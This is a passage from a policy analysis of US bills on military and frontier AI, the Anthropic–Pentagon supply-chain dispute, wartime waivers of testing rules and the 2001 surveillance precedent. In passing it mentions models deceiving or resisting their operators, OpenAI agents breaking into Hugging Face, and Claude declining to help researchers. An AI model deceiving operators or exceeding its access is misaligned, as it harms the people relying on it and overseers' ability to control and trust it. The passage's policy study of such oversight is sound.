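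Negotiators can add or drop a provision at this stage, as they did with Senator Banks's chip-export proposals. In 2025 Nvidia, backed by the White House, persuaded them to remove his bill giving American buyers priority in buying advanced AI chips. In December 2026 negotiators agreed to include three chip-export measures, one of them his, after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Eastland noted that the administration typically lobbies for final changes while negotiators reconcile the two versions. Business groups also state their views then, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees on 6 October.

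S. 5601 could benefit from the same fear of espionage, since it would make AI companies explain how they guard against insider threats. It is at a disadvantage because Banks and Gillibrand introduced it on 29 September, more than three months after the committees had finished their drafts, so neither chamber's committee bill included it.

### What Gillibrand gave up to win a Republican sponsor

S. 4656 has one sponsor, a Democrat, who is also sponsoring S. 5601 with a Republican. The table compares the June bill with press accounts of the September one.

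| Subject | S. 4656 (Gillibrand) | S. 5601 (Banks and Gillibrand) |
|---|---|---|
| Senior official's approval before high-consequence use | Required | Absent |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | From development onwards | Absent |
| AI selecting nuclear targets or launching | Banned | Absent |
| AI tracking or profiling people in the United States | Restricted | Absent |
| Company reports of theft and worrying model behaviour | Required | Required |
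| Notice to Congress | Within seven days | Within seven days of an urgent report |
| Security practices described in bids and certified every 90 days | Absent | Required |

All the provisions left out of the second bill would have restricted what the Pentagon may do with AI. The bill kept the duties on suppliers and added new ones because of Banks's concern with spies. It also still covers worrying behaviour by the model itself, which was Gillibrand's main gain, because a bill about espionage alone would not have covered it.

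Republicans accept some duties on the Pentagon. A Republican-led committee put Section 1501, which would make the department report its own failures, in the House bill. Republicans seem more opposed to rules that make the Pentagon ask permission than to rules that make it inform someone. Gillibrand's approval rule would require permission, even though the official giving it works for the Pentagon.

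Under S. 5601, the Pentagon could keep using a company's targeting model even after the company reported that the model had deceived its operators. But Congress would usually know within weeks, and its members could then demand the restrictions that the bill omits. Supporters of S. 4656 can reasonably treat the joint bill as a first stage, provided they do not treat its passage as settling the approval question.

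### Whether a general frontier-AI law would reach defence systems

The FRONTIER Act is the best-known attempt at such a law. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan's November rewrite would leave stronger state laws in place, widen incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not signed on to it.

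The Act would reach defence systems only indirectly, because its duties fall on developers. A company that sells a model to the public would owe those duties for that model even if the Pentagon also bought it. Nothing in the published descriptions would bind an agency that trains its own model. It is unclear whether the Act would cover a classified copy of a publicly sold model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that Trahan had published a section-by-section summary but no bill text by 26 November. The copy would be covered if the bill's definition includes any model above a threshold, whoever the customer is, but probably not if it includes only models offered commercially.

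The *SAFE AI Act*, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November, raises the same question. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Beyer was still asking experts for comments on the text, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Anyone who wants the bill to cover defence models therefore has a chance to propose wording before it is final.

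The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wrote for civilian systems, shows what can go wrong if sponsors ignore military customers. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

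A version sold only to the Pentagon under an agreement capped at $200 million could not reach the $500 million threshold on that income, but it would qualify immediately if officials counted it as part of the public product. The company would then be legally required to keep a shutdown switch, while NSPM-11 directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable a system troops depend on. Congress could resolve this conflict by giving a named Pentagon official control of the switch for military copies and requiring that official to answer shutdown requests within hours.

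### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier might try to set safety conditions without waiting for these bills. Anthropic did, and the consequences have shaped how other companies and Congress see the problem.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* recounts that Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed in the winter, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He signed the formal determination four days later, on 3 March 2026. It allowed the government to stop its contractors and their subcontractors from using Anthropic's products, so the company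 stood to lose far more than its own contract.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. One was a section of the military code on supply-chain risk. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, held that the designation under that section was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. She interpreted the section as requiring the supplier to have a bad motive, and she found none.

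The other law was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld that designation two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government pointed to one agency where Claude had declined to help researchers, and to Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would breach its terms. Officials feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. The judges held that the act requires a risk, regardless of the supplier's intentions.

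The ruling is open to serious objections. Anthropic had resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was deployed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every AI developer trains its models, so on that reasoning the Pentagon could call any developer a risk. Judge Henderson, who dissented, would have required malicious intent under this law as well.

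Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national-security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations backed the request, warning that no company could promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

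On 18 November the administration urged the D.C. Circuit to deny a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

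The Pentagon has not strictly boycotted Anthropic. It used the company's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November Emil Michael said the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refuses to support. He attributed the designation to the company's terms of service, which he said rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are broader than the two objections that started the dispute.

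The case shows why safety conditions set by a single supplier may not hold. Anthropic could bear losing an agreement worth at most $200 million, since investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November. A smaller company might have dropped its conditions. The Pentagon could also switch suppliers, because eight other companies agreed in May to supply AI for "lawful operational use". If Congress imposed the same conditions on every supplier, the Pentagon could not avoid them by switching, and no company would lose business for insisting on them.

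Even a statute would need protection against the appeals court's reasoning. If a law required companies to report when a model resisted its operators, the Pentagon could cite a company's report as evidence of unreliability and exclude the company. The same could happen if a required test rewarded a model for waiting when nobody answered its request for permission, because waiting in the middle of an operation can look like refusal. A drafter could add this sentence: "The Secretary may not base an exclusion on a safeguard that this Act requires, or on a report made under it." The Secretary could still exclude a supplier on other evidence.

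The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is weaker evidence about whether officials would accept testing requirements. Anthropic was trying to rule out particular military uses, and the Pentagon objected that a private company should not decide which lawful operations go ahead. A requirement to measure how often a model deceives its operators leaves that decision with the government. Officials who reject Anthropic's terms might accept such tests, or at least find it harder to justify refusing them.

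### What the White House, the Pentagon, companies and advocates want

Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, an industry he regards as vital to global competition and the stock market. He has encouraged companies to police themselves, and the accord they signed with him that month takes the same approach. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord does not rule out future regulation. For defence AI, his administration accepts testing by the agencies themselves but objects to anything that lets a company or an outside body hold up a deployment.

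The Pentagon's interests differ slightly from the White House's. S. 5601 would give the Pentagon information about its suppliers that it now has to ask for, while placing few limits on it. Pentagon officials have more reason to resist Gillibrand's approval rule, because the department's AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect models, and because they would have to write and defend the assessments.

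The developers have asked for government supervision but have not settled how much they would accept. Many of their leaders said in the autumn that governments could have a crucial role in overseeing AI development. A company that already submits its models to government tests, as OpenAI does, has a commercial reason to want its competitors to face the same requirement. It has less reason to want the Pentagon to keep records of its security practices or Congress to be told about its failures.

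The Center for American Progress advocates statutory limits on military AI, while the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute advocates outside audits of every frontier developer. Nat Purser, the institute's US policy director, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. That argument is stronger for a classified copy of a model, which fewer people can examine. But an audit at the company would not cover that copy without the agency's consent.

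### The election, the veto and the 2026 incidents

In November 2026 Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January. The outgoing Congress is finishing the FY2027 defence bill, so the election will mainly affect the FY2028 bill, which committees will start drafting in 2027. S. 4656, S. 5601 and the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless the outgoing Congress passes them, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

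Democrats have majorities in both chambers, but they would need Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate or to override a veto. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans if every member voted. That is a high bar for a bill regulating AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) concluded that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, despite bipartisan interest.

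An AI provision is harder to veto in a defence bill, because the president would have to veto pay and weapons programmes too. Trump did veto the FY2021 defence bill, in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days. A Democratic committee could therefore put a stronger contractor duty in the FY2028 bill and expect it to survive, if enough Republicans wanted the rest of the bill. The White House could still try to remove the provision in negotiations.

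Voters sent a less specific message than some Democrats suggest. In one exit poll, 56 percent called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined two subjects. Voters also passed more than 40 measures restricting data centres, so they may have been thinking more about electricity bills than model behaviour, and few can have had military AI in mind.

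Party leaders also disagree about who should handle AI. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, did not rule out a special panel, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction. This may help the defence proposals. The armed services committees already control the defence bill and can add a testing rule for the Pentagon without anyone's permission, whereas a general AI law would have to pass through several committees.

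The agent incidents of 2026 gave both parties a reason to act. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill-switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. In November, more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of serious AI failures and inform Congress's response. But the incidents strengthened the case for reporting more than for restricting military use, because the failures that became public happened at companies. Lieu's bill would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, since it excludes structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others. If Congress learned of a comparable failure on a military network, opinion would probably shift much further.

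Congress can begin oversight without new legislation. Democrats have promised close scrutiny of the Pentagon's contracts, and from January their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. In November, however, the White House ordered contractors to consult it about congressional requests for information. The order may slow the voluntary answers on which committees usually rely, but it cannot cancel a subpoena or a legal duty, so the new majority has a practical reason to prefer reporting required by law.

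### Europe's governments

No European government is known to support a narrower exemption for national-security AI. The clearest evidence of their views is the Council's 2022 position on the AI Act, in which they collectively asked for a wider exemption. Civil-liberties organisations failed to persuade them to narrow it while the Act was still being negotiated.

Changing the Act now would be harder. The Commission would have to propose an amendment, and the Parliament and the Council would have to agree. Council approval normally requires 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Defence ministries, which benefit from the exemption, would advise their governments on the vote.

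Smaller steps would avoid that vote, though none would bind a state that preferred to do nothing. The Commission could publish guidance on when a model's use is "exclusively" military, which might stop a company from escaping its duties by renaming a product. A government could also apply the Council of Europe convention to its own intelligence services, or write its own test requirements into defence contracts.

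### Ranking the proposals

The estimates below run to the end of 2027, long enough for two American defence bills. They are rough judgments, and their ranking is more reliable than the numbers.

| Rank | Proposal | Chance of adoption | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reporting of AI incidents inside the Pentagon | About 85% | Both committees' bills include a version, and no outsider gains a say over deployment |
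| 2 | Security standards for the Pentagon's AI agents | About 75% | They fit the White House's concern with security and support wider use of agents |
| 3 | Review and testing of autonomous weapons and AI written into law | About 60% | The Senate committee backs it, but negotiators may loosen the prohibited uses |
| 4 | Reporting by large AI contractors, as in S. 5601 | About 50% | It has sponsors from both parties but missed the committee drafts |
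| 5 | Binding failure limits in Other Transaction agreements | About 25% | No new law is needed, but the Pentagon would have to restrict itself |
| 6 | A general frontier-AI law that covers dual-use models | About 20% | It needs Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers |
| 7 | Approval by a senior official for high-consequence uses, as in S. 4656 | About 10% | It has one sponsor, and the Pentagon and White House have reason to resist |
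| 8 | An independent cleared reviewer | About 5% | It would lack a sponsor in the defence bills and face a dispute over dismissals |
| 9 | A narrower exemption in the EU's AI Act | Under 5% | Governments would have to give up an exemption they asked for |

The fourth place is the hardest to judge. S. 5601 could enter the FY2027 bill in the last days of negotiation, as the chip measures did, but those had been in development for months and House and Senate leaders had approved them. The FY2028 bill offers a better chance, because Gillibrand will then be in the majority and the fear of espionage that Banks appeals to is unlikely to have faded. The main danger is a compromise that makes the duties voluntary, along the lines of Jackson's amendment. Defense Daily reports that Jackson is one of two Republicans competing to lead their party on the House committee, so he may help negotiate the bill.

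The use of failure limits could spread quickly if Congress required the Pentagon to record one before each test and report the result, rather than setting the limits itself. This kind of requirement is easier to adopt because the department would provide information and keep the decision. The same difference separates S. 5601 from S. 4656.

A general frontier-AI law could also become more likely if companies pressed Trump for a deal to get relief from differing state laws. Its sponsors might then offer a defence exemption to win his signature. Supporters of military safeguards would do better to seek the contractor and incident rules in the defence bill first, so that a broad exemption in a later law does not leave the classified copy of a model without any rules.

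## Judging whether the requirements would hold in a crisis

Even if Congress enacted these proposals, they could fail in a war. Officials can formally waive a rule if its text lets them, and government lawyers can interpret it so narrowly that it no longer applies. An agency can quietly stop complying, the people who check compliance can lose their jobs, and Congress can change the law. The warrantless surveillance that President George W. Bush ordered in 2001 is the best-documented American example of a strict statute failing in an emergency.

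### The surveillance programme of 2001

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government needed an order from a special court to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. In an emergency, the Attorney General could approve surveillance first and apply to the court within 24 hours. After a declaration of war, the President could authorize surveillance without court orders for 15 days, to give Congress time to consider amending the act. Anyone who deliberately broke the act faced up to five years in prison.

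On 4 October 2001 Bush secretly authorised the NSA to bypass the court. The agency collected the international calls and emails of people it linked to al-Qaeda, along with telephone and internet records in bulk. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the programme on the day he learned of it. Four weeks later John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, produced the first written legal opinion supporting it, relying on the President's powers as commander in chief. The administration later also argued that Congress had authorised the surveillance by voting for military force after the September attacks. In 2009 the department's inspector general criticised the reliance on one lawyer and found his analysis factually flawed.

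The administration could have asked Congress for a change. Congress was amending the same act that autumn, and in December it extended the emergency period to 72 hours. In 2005 Alberto Gonzales, by then Attorney General, gave two reasons for not using the act. The emergency procedure still required lawyers to make a case for each target, which he considered too slow, and members of Congress had advised that an amendment would be difficult to obtain. Commanders could make a similar complaint about testing every new version of a model. An emergency exception that works for a few urgent cases will not satisfy officials who want to act on thousands.

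The act did not fail completely. The court approved more than 1,700 surveillance orders in 2003, while the secret programme was running. When the Justice Department's leaders refused to certify the programme, Bush first renewed it with the signature of Gonzales, then White House counsel, in place of the Attorney General's. He changed the programme in March 2004, after the department's leaders prepared to resign.

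*The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, and the government moved it under court orders in January 2007. Congress then changed the law with a temporary act in 2007 and a longer-lasting one in 2008. The 2008 act let the NSA collect foreigners' communications inside the United States without individual orders and shielded telephone companies from lawsuits over their help. It legalised much of what the administration had done, but strengthened one protection by requiring court orders for surveillance of Americans abroad. The Justice Department never prosecuted anyone for running the programme.

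The comparison is discouraging for military AI because the surveillance act had criminal penalties and a court, while S. 4656, Gillibrand's bill on high-consequence uses, has neither. But a targeting tool would be harder to hide than a wiretapping programme, since thousands of operators and contractors' engineers might use it.

### Waivers in the rules themselves

The Pentagon's rapid acquisition authority is the clearest example of a planned exception for war. Congress created it in 2002 and strengthened it in 2004, when troops in Iraq needed protection against roadside bombs. Once the Secretary of Defense finds in writing that equipment is urgently needed, officials may set aside any law, policy or regulation on its requirements, testing or contracting. Congress first limited this power to shortfalls that had caused combat casualties, and later extended it to expected casualties, mission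 failure and cyberattacks.

The authority has useful limits. The original law required testers to assess the equipment and report its faults to whoever decided on deployment. It barred the Pentagon from making any fault the deciding factor, so a commander could still send out equipment with known faults. The 2004 version also required purchases to move to the normal system within two years and did not let officials waive criminal penalties.

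Fielding equipment before testing is finished can save lives. In 2007 the Pentagon shipped mine-resistant trucks to Iraq while testers were still working on them, and the trucks protected troops far better than the vehicles they replaced. But faults are easier to find in an armoured truck than in a targeting model, because engineers can see where a blast got through. If a model confuses schools with barracks, the fault may go unnoticed until someone checks the ground after a strike.

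Directive 3000.09, the autonomous-weapons policy, has a broader waiver, which requires only an "urgent military need" and does not tie that need to casualties. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waiver as a loophole carried over from the 2012 version. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the directive's review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or that officials had waived it.

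Congress removed some of that uncertainty with section 1061 of the FY2026 defence act, which requires notice of each waiver. But Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, noted that the section doesn't limit the scope of the waivers. Under the section, a Deputy Secretary could waive the review for every autonomous drone in a theatre of war, as long as he told the committees. The waiver clause could also change, because NSPM-11 ordered a new version of the directive by early September.

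### Rules that lapse without a waiver

An agency can disregard a rule without seeking permission. By law, the Pentagon's operational test office must publish the annual reports it sends to Congress. In 2026 it took them off its public website and limited access to people with a Defense Department identity card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That concern is plausible, but the department could have asked Congress to change the law. Outsiders noticed the removal because the reports had been public for years, but they would not have noticed a missing classified test result.

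The same office shows how a rule can fail when the staff who enforce it are cut. Hegseth said his 2025 cuts to the office removed duplication. Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) quoted unnamed sources who said senior leaders also worried that testers would slow Golden Dome, Trump's missile-defence project, and raise its cost. According to the sources, the office had just put the project on its oversight list, and this was one reason for the cuts among several.

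Within a year, the number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing or ended. The office was also monitoring only 15 of about 110 projects in a faster purchasing track, and its staff warned that the armed services could use such tracks to avoid tests required by law. Military Times reported that GAO found a risk of faulty weapons reaching troops but no confirmed case. The privacy and nuclear safety boards similarly lost their quorums, and in each case the legal duty remained in force.

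### Whether the war with Iran relaxed AI testing rules

The war that began on 28 February 2026 is the first large test of these rules with frontier models in use. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Reviewers can work in parallel, so this average doesn't show how long they spent on each target. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, put the total at 13,500 strikes and reported that the Maven Smart System supported almost all of them.

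No public report shows that the Pentagon formally relaxed an AI testing rule for these operations. Directive 3000.09 was still in force in May, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). The lack of reports is weak evidence that no rule was relaxed, because the committees that receive waiver notices do not have to publish them.

It is also possible that officials had no need to relax anything, since a rule can stay in force throughout a war without covering the main wartime use of AI. The directive's senior review applies to weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action, whereas Maven proposes targets for people to approve. The Pentagon-wide assessments under section 1533 are not due until 2028. Lyngaas reported that the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions but otherwise sets no explicit limit on where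 AI may be used in choosing and striking targets.

In April, during the war, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In it, the Pentagon anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A spokesperson said the changes came from a process lasting several years, and Bloomberg could not tell whether the war had influenced them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

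The case of Anthropic's model Claude shows how hard it is to withdraw a tool during a war. When Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, he gave contractors six months to stop working with it. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) cited people familiar with the operations who described Claude as central to them. Contractors could use Claude this way during the six-month period. If the Pentagon needed that long to replace a supplier it had publicly denounced, it would probably resist a rule requiring it to switch off a faulty model within days.

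### Testing S. 4656 against an urgent request

Suppose Congress has passed S. 4656 and a war begins. On day 0 a commander asks for a new AI tool that recommends targets from drone video. Nobody has tested it in the field. Recommending targets for lethal operations counts as a high-consequence use, so a senior official must first determine in writing that the tool meets the bill's eight requirements.

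The U.S. Senate text has no emergency exception to that determination, but it requires the official to complete the eight steps only "as appropriate to the application". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a short trial on recorded video is enough because a person reviews every recommendation. A congressional lawyer could answer that the phrase refers to the kind of tool, not the urgency of the war, and that a tool for choosing people to kill needs more testing than almost any other. The second reading fits the words better, but the Pentagon's lawyers would decide first, probably in a classified opinion.

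The timetable below assumes that testers spend two days on simulations and the official signs on day 3. The ordinary 15-day notice to Congress must summarise the tests, so the Secretary cannot properly send it until the tests are finished.

| Day | What happens | Who could object | What the objection could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The commander asks for the tool | The command's lawyers; the company that built it | The Secretary can overrule the lawyers, and the company risks losing the business |
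| 1–2 | Testers run simulations and lawyers review the tool | The operational test office; the Pentagon's general counsel | A written warning, but the bill does not require their consent |
| 3 | The official signs and troops start using the tool | The official | A refusal, unless the Secretary designates someone else of sufficient rank |
| 5 | The committees receive notice under the emergency exception | Committee members | A briefing, a hearing, or limits in a later bill |
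| 18 | Earliest first use without the exception | Committee members, who would have known since day 3 | Pressure on the Secretary before anyone used the tool |

The Secretary can use the exception by finding "extraordinary circumstances affecting the national security of the United States" and explaining them in the notice. Almost any war would qualify, so the exception removes the 15 days in which Congress could object before the first strike. The notice still creates a record, and a false or thin explanation could embarrass the Secretary later.

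Congress might not be notified, because the notification duty covers only the first deployment of a category and the Pentagon could describe the tool as an update to Maven. Members might then learn of it only at the annual briefing, up to a year later. The Secretary has 180 days after enactment to set up the process for designating high-consequence uses, and during that time he could argue that no approval rule applied yet.

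Courts would be unlikely to enforce the requirements. A federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the 2001 surveillance in 2007 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had monitored them. In 2010, another refused to rule on the 1998 American strike on a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory, holding that the owners' claims raised political questions. Operators who thought the tool was unsafe could report it to the inspector general, but S. 4656 does not protect them from retaliation.

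S. 4656 also does not mention rapid acquisition. The Pentagon could argue that its power to waive testing laws for urgent acquisitions covers the bill's testing step. Congress's lawyers would reply that the bill is newer and more specific, and that it governs use as well as purchase. Drafters could settle the question by adding a sentence: "No authority to waive testing requirements for urgent acquisition applies to the determination required by this section."

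The rules for autonomous weapons are much stricter. For the types the bill permits, the Secretary must send Congress a certification 30 days before fielding, with no emergency exception. Any other type needs a joint resolution that names the system and its mission. The bill speeds this up by taking the resolution away from a committee after 20 days and limiting Senate debate to 10 hours, but it sets no comparable limit for the House. An approval lasts three years.

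Congress can act quickly when it wants to. In September 2001, both chambers authorised force three days after the attacks. But if Congress hesitated while missiles were hitting American ships, a president would be tempted to claim power as commander in chief, as Bush did. Officials could also relabel the weapon as semi-autonomous by adding an operator who chooses a group of targets at the start. A brief emergency path, with a notice and an early expiry date, might therefore hold better than an absolute 30-day wait, but officials would use the easier path more often.

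### What the remedies would and would not stop

Several changes to the bills could make them more durable. None would work against every kind of failure.

| Remedy | Formal waiver | Legal reinterpretation | Quiet non-compliance | Loss of staff or quorum | Amendment by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waivers that expire | Shortens it | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Automatic return to the rule | Ends it without a new decision | No effect | Little effect | Helps, because inaction no longer extends a waiver | No effect |
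| Duties nobody can waive | Blocks it for those duties | Helps if the duties are concrete | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Tests finished in peacetime | Reduces the need | Reduces the need | Little effect | Helps, if testing is complete before the cuts | Reduces the pressure |
| Reviewer told in real time | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes some of it | Fails if the reviewer is gone | Gives Congress better evidence |

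An expiry date on a waiver limits little by itself, but it forces someone to sign again. President George W. Bush's surveillance orders expired about every 45 days, and by December 2005 he had renewed them more than 30 times. In March 2004, however, an order was about to expire and its renewal needed the Attorney General's certification, which prompted the Justice Department's leaders to object. A waiver of an AI test could last 30 days, with each renewal signed by a more senior official and sent to Congress with any test results received since the last one.

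When a waiver ends, the law should automatically require troops to stop using the tool unless it has passed its tests. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 similarly requires a president to end unauthorised hostilities after 60 days. In 2011 the Obama administration continued the air campaign in Libya past that limit, arguing that the limited operations were not "hostilities". Drafters should therefore tie the deadline to an observable fact, such as the date a unit first used the tool, instead of a word that lawyers can interpret narrowly. Units also need a substitute ready, since a commander who depends on a tool will press hard to keep it.

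**Duties that nobody can waive.** This list should be short, because a command under attack will ignore duties it cannot perform. It could require the Pentagon to:

- keep logs of what the tool recommended and what operators decided
- name the person accountable for its use
- check that operators can switch it off
- record the results of every test, including failures
- tell Congress within 48 hours of first use

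S. 4656 already has versions of most of these, but it qualifies several with "as appropriate to the application". Removing that phrase from these items would leave lawyers less to argue over, but it would not make officials comply. The test office stopped publishing reports even though it had no authority to waive its duty to publish them.

The list could also include a minimum test. At the speeds seen in AISI's cyber exercises, testers could complete 300 simulated runs in about two days, although a targeting aid would need its own scenarios. While urgency is a good reason to skip a month of field trials with troops, it is a much weaker reason to skip two days of simulation.

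The Pentagon could test models in peacetime, approve each for specific uses, and let commanders choose among them without a new approval. This is the only remedy that removes much of the reason for a waiver. Section 1533 could supply the framework, if the Pentagon finishes it on time. But models change quickly and wars bring unexpected tasks, so a commander may want a version released last week. The same test office would also need staff. Pressure from the war may lead managers to see tests as an obstacle. In August, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told defence companies that "years-long development cycles are not acceptable" (Demir, 2026, *Pentagon urges US defense firms to accelerate weapons production amid depleted stocks*), though he was writing about weapons production, not AI testing.

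**A reviewer told in real time.** In 2001 the White House told a few people outside the executive branch about the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme. From early 2002 the presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew about it. A few senior members of Congress were briefed but could not discuss the programme with their staff. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in 2003 that, without staff or lawyers to consult, he could not fully evaluate the activities, much less endorse them. He kept a sealed copy of the letter.

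A reviewer who learns of a waiver needs technical staff with clearances and a way to object. For example, the law could give the reviewer 72 hours to send a written opinion to the Secretary, then let the reviewer send it to the full armed services committees, while troops continue to have access to the tool. Officials could still hide a deployment from the reviewer, so the law should also require contractors to report any request to supply an untested model for operational use. The contractors' records would then be a second source of information about deployments.

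A later Congress can loosen any rule, however it is drafted, and may have good reasons to. Supporters can ask that any loosening in a crisis be temporary. The 2007 surveillance act, for example, had a six-month limit, which Congress extended briefly before letting the act lapse. Members spent months on the replacement.

### Whether an accident would tighten the rules

A crisis can also produce rules. The 1978 surveillance act followed Senate investigations that had exposed decades of spying on Americans. A serious failure of military AI might similarly lead to rules on testing, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

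On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, and cited media reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. In May, Lyngaas had found it unclear whether AI played any part. By 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings, and lawmakers cannot easily write a rule to prevent similar strikes until the cause is established.

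The response so far has been mixed, since the April targeting doctrine added both material on preventing civilian harm and passages on AI initiating actions. Larry Lewis, who once advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools and so do not get them. In his view, the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. If an outdated database entry caused the Minab error, a test before deployment might have missed it, because the model could have processed the wrong information correctly.

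An earlier accident in the same region changed training more than law. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew, and the Navy later funded research into how crews make decisions under stress. The Hugging Face break-in led to a bill sooner, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but its victim was an American company and OpenAI had admitted the cause.

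A crisis could lead to tighter or looser rules, depending on what people blame for it. After the September 2001 attacks, many officials blamed limits on intelligence gathering, and Congress loosened them. If American forces lost a battle because an approval came too late, Congress could loosen AI testing requirements too. Supporters of the rules should therefore record how long each approval takes, so they can show whether testing caused a delay.

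Neither S. 4656 nor section 1501 of the House bill guarantees that Congress would learn quickly of an accident like the one at Minab. An out-of-date map might not count as an incident under S. 4656, and the report under section 1501 is annual. The article in Foreign Policy In Focus argues for a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. The pause would be the hardest of these to maintain in wartime. One version would suspend only the AI function involved, within 48 hours of credible evidence that it had contributed to the deaths, and let troops keep using their other methods. The Secretary could lift the suspension by giving the committees a written reason and a date for the audit's results.

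Supporters have the best chance of passing such a rule if they write it before they need it. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and much of it came from proposals made before the attacks.
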